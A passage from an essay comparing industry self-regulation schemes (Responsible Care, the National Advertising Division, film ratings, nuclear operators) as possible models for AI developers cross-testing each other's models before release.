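Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly over the next six years. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, so their study doesn't prove that membership made companies worse. They also found no sign that it made companies better.

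Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period. The improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to non-members. Lenox later credited the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier.

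A programme without penalties can attract poor performers because they benefit most from looking respectable. Imagine a dirty company that expects membership to save it $6 million in protests and lawsuits, while following the rules would cost it $8 million. It would not join if it had to keep its promises. But if nobody checks, it can join, ignore the rules and gain the whole $6 million. In general, a company gains by joining and ignoring the rules if

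*V* > *qS*,

where *V* is what membership is worth, *q* is the chance of exposure and *S* is the loss that exposure would bring. If exposure would cost the dirty company $20 million, it would still join and ignore the rules as long as the chance of exposure was below 30%.

Cross-testing could attract careless developers in the same way. Such a developer could advertise that rivals had tested its model even if it gave them only two days and ignored their findings. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that companies also have a reason to leave self-regulation to others, since the whole industry often suffers when it fails.

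In two studies published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001, but that membership substantially reduced industrial accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a similar programme might make AI developers better at protecting their own systems than at protecting other people.

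By 2002 the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with independent checks. It then began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The trade journalist Nick Basta called the programme's compulsory audits remarkable, especially given the industry's economic troubles. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme. These accounts show that the rules became stricter, but not that emissions or accidents fell faster after certification. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing pollution without establishing that its pollution has fallen.

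### The National Advertising Division

The advertising industry has the most useful procedure for deciding whether a competitor's complaint is true. It set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation, according to BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that runs NAD. A company that thinks a competitor's advertisement is misleading can file a challenge, and NAD's lawyers decide whether the evidence supports the advertisement's claims.

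The advertiser has to prove its claim. A challenger only has to raise a reasonable question about the evidence, whereas in court it would usually have to prove the advertisement false. A lawyer writing in Food Safety Magazine examined 66 cases from 2017 and 2018 and found that challengers had a good success rate, which he attributed partly to these rules. If a developer advertised that its model never helped with cyberattacks, a rival could challenge the claim today, and the developer would have to produce supporting tests.

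The procedure also limits some of the problems that a rival's warning creates. An advertiser can show trade secrets to NAD without revealing them to its competitor. NAD publishes its decision and a press release, but the companies agree not to use them in their own promotion, so a challenger can't advertise its win. The quickest of NAD's three procedures, for simple disputes, takes about 20 business days. That is longer than the week or two Musk suggested for testing a model, but much shorter than a lawsuit.

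Either side can appeal a decision by the National Advertising Division (NAD) to the National Advertising Review Board, whose panel members come mostly from the advertising industry. In one case from a collection published by BBB National Programs (2024), NAD supported some of the claims on the property website Apartments.com but not others, and the site's owner appealed. The collection also includes an appeal over Procter & Gamble's advertising for Febreze. Each published decision includes the reasoning as well as the verdict, which helps other advertisers work out what evidence they will need.

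Companies don't have to take part or obey the decision, but most do. The National Law Review's *What Happens Next When a Company Declines to Follow an NAD Decision?* (2025) describes compliance as "generally quite high", and the system's administrators have claimed rates above 90%. A rate based only on participating companies would leave out those that refused to take part, which are probably less willing to change their advertisements.

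NAD can refer a company that refuses to take part or comply to the FTC. The FTC doesn't have to act on a referral, but in 2018 its chairman, Joseph Simons, said that it reviewed them thoroughly. BBB National Programs' *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019) argues that, given the agency's record, advertisers shouldn't assume it will be too busy to follow up. BBB National Programs is NAD's parent organisation and is promoting its own system, but the reasoning is sound, since changing an advertisement after losing at NAD usually costs a company less than defending itself against a federal investigation. A published decision can also lead to a consumer class action, as *Self-Regulation of Advertising in the United States* discusses.

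The National Advertising Division (NAD), which reviews companies' challenges to their competitors' advertising, offers a good template for judging a disputed safety finding. The rival would present its tests to specialists who worked for neither company, the developer would answer with its own evidence, and the specialists would publish their reasons. But NAD judges advertising and doesn't decide whether companies can release products, so if a developer made no safety claims, NAD would have nothing to review, however dangerous the model was. Companies would also lose far less money by withdrawing a claim than by withdrawing a model, so they probably wouldn't comply as often as they do with NAD. And wrongly letting a misleading advertisement run for another month would do much less harm than wrongly letting a developer release a model that could help people attack hospitals.

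### What AI developers have in common with these industries

The table compares the four systems with Musk's proposal. The entry for Responsible Care describes it before outside certification.

| System | Who judges | What the public learns | Who makes a bad verdict costly | Government power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | Parents with no ties to the industry | The rating and a short reason | Cinemas and parents | Threat of censorship, later FTC checks |
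| Nuclear operators | INPO staff and people from other plants | Normally nothing | The board, other operators, insurers and the NRC | The NRC can shut a plant |
| Responsible Care | Each company itself | That the company is a member | Almost nobody | Environmental law, separate from the programme |
| Advertising | NAD's lawyers | The decision and its reasons | The FTC, customers and consumers who sue | The FTC can act against deception |
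| Musk's plan | Rival developers | A warning if the developer leaves a flaw unfixed | Courts, customers and investors | General laws, with no power to approve releases |

Film ratings, INPO and NAD all seem to have influenced companies more than early Responsible Care did. In all three, the people who first judged a case did not stand to win customers from the company involved. INPO's inspectors often came from other utilities, but those utilities mostly served different areas. Musk's plan lacks this protection, and the Hydrolevel affair shows how badly a safety ruling can go wrong when a competitor secretly helps write it. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer to those three systems by appointing outside evaluators, although some of these evaluators have commercial ties to the companies they examine.

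In all three systems, someone outside the system could also act on a verdict. A cinema could turn a child away, the NRC could close a reactor, and the FTC could investigate an advertiser. Courts can eventually make an AI developer pay for harm, and California is asking a judge to restrict how OpenAI tests its models. But these cases take far longer than releasing a model, and the accord's auditors can't stop a release. In King's later view, effective self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government action, and also need impartial checks.

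AI developers share some of the conditions that helped the nuclear industry. There are only a few leading companies, and a serious accident at one could bring new restrictions on all of them. The public also doubts whether they can police themselves. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, found that trade associations acted as regulators only in industries that people distrusted or thought unsafe. But nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident through their insurance, whereas an AI developer might gain customers after a rival's accident. Most insurers would also rather exclude AI from their policies than inspect it.

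An American standards body that tests leading models before release could supply some of the missing authority. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, endorsed the idea. FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms, but federal law requires most of them to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. It can fine firms or expel them from the business. An AI body would need a statute to have the same power over developers that refused to join.
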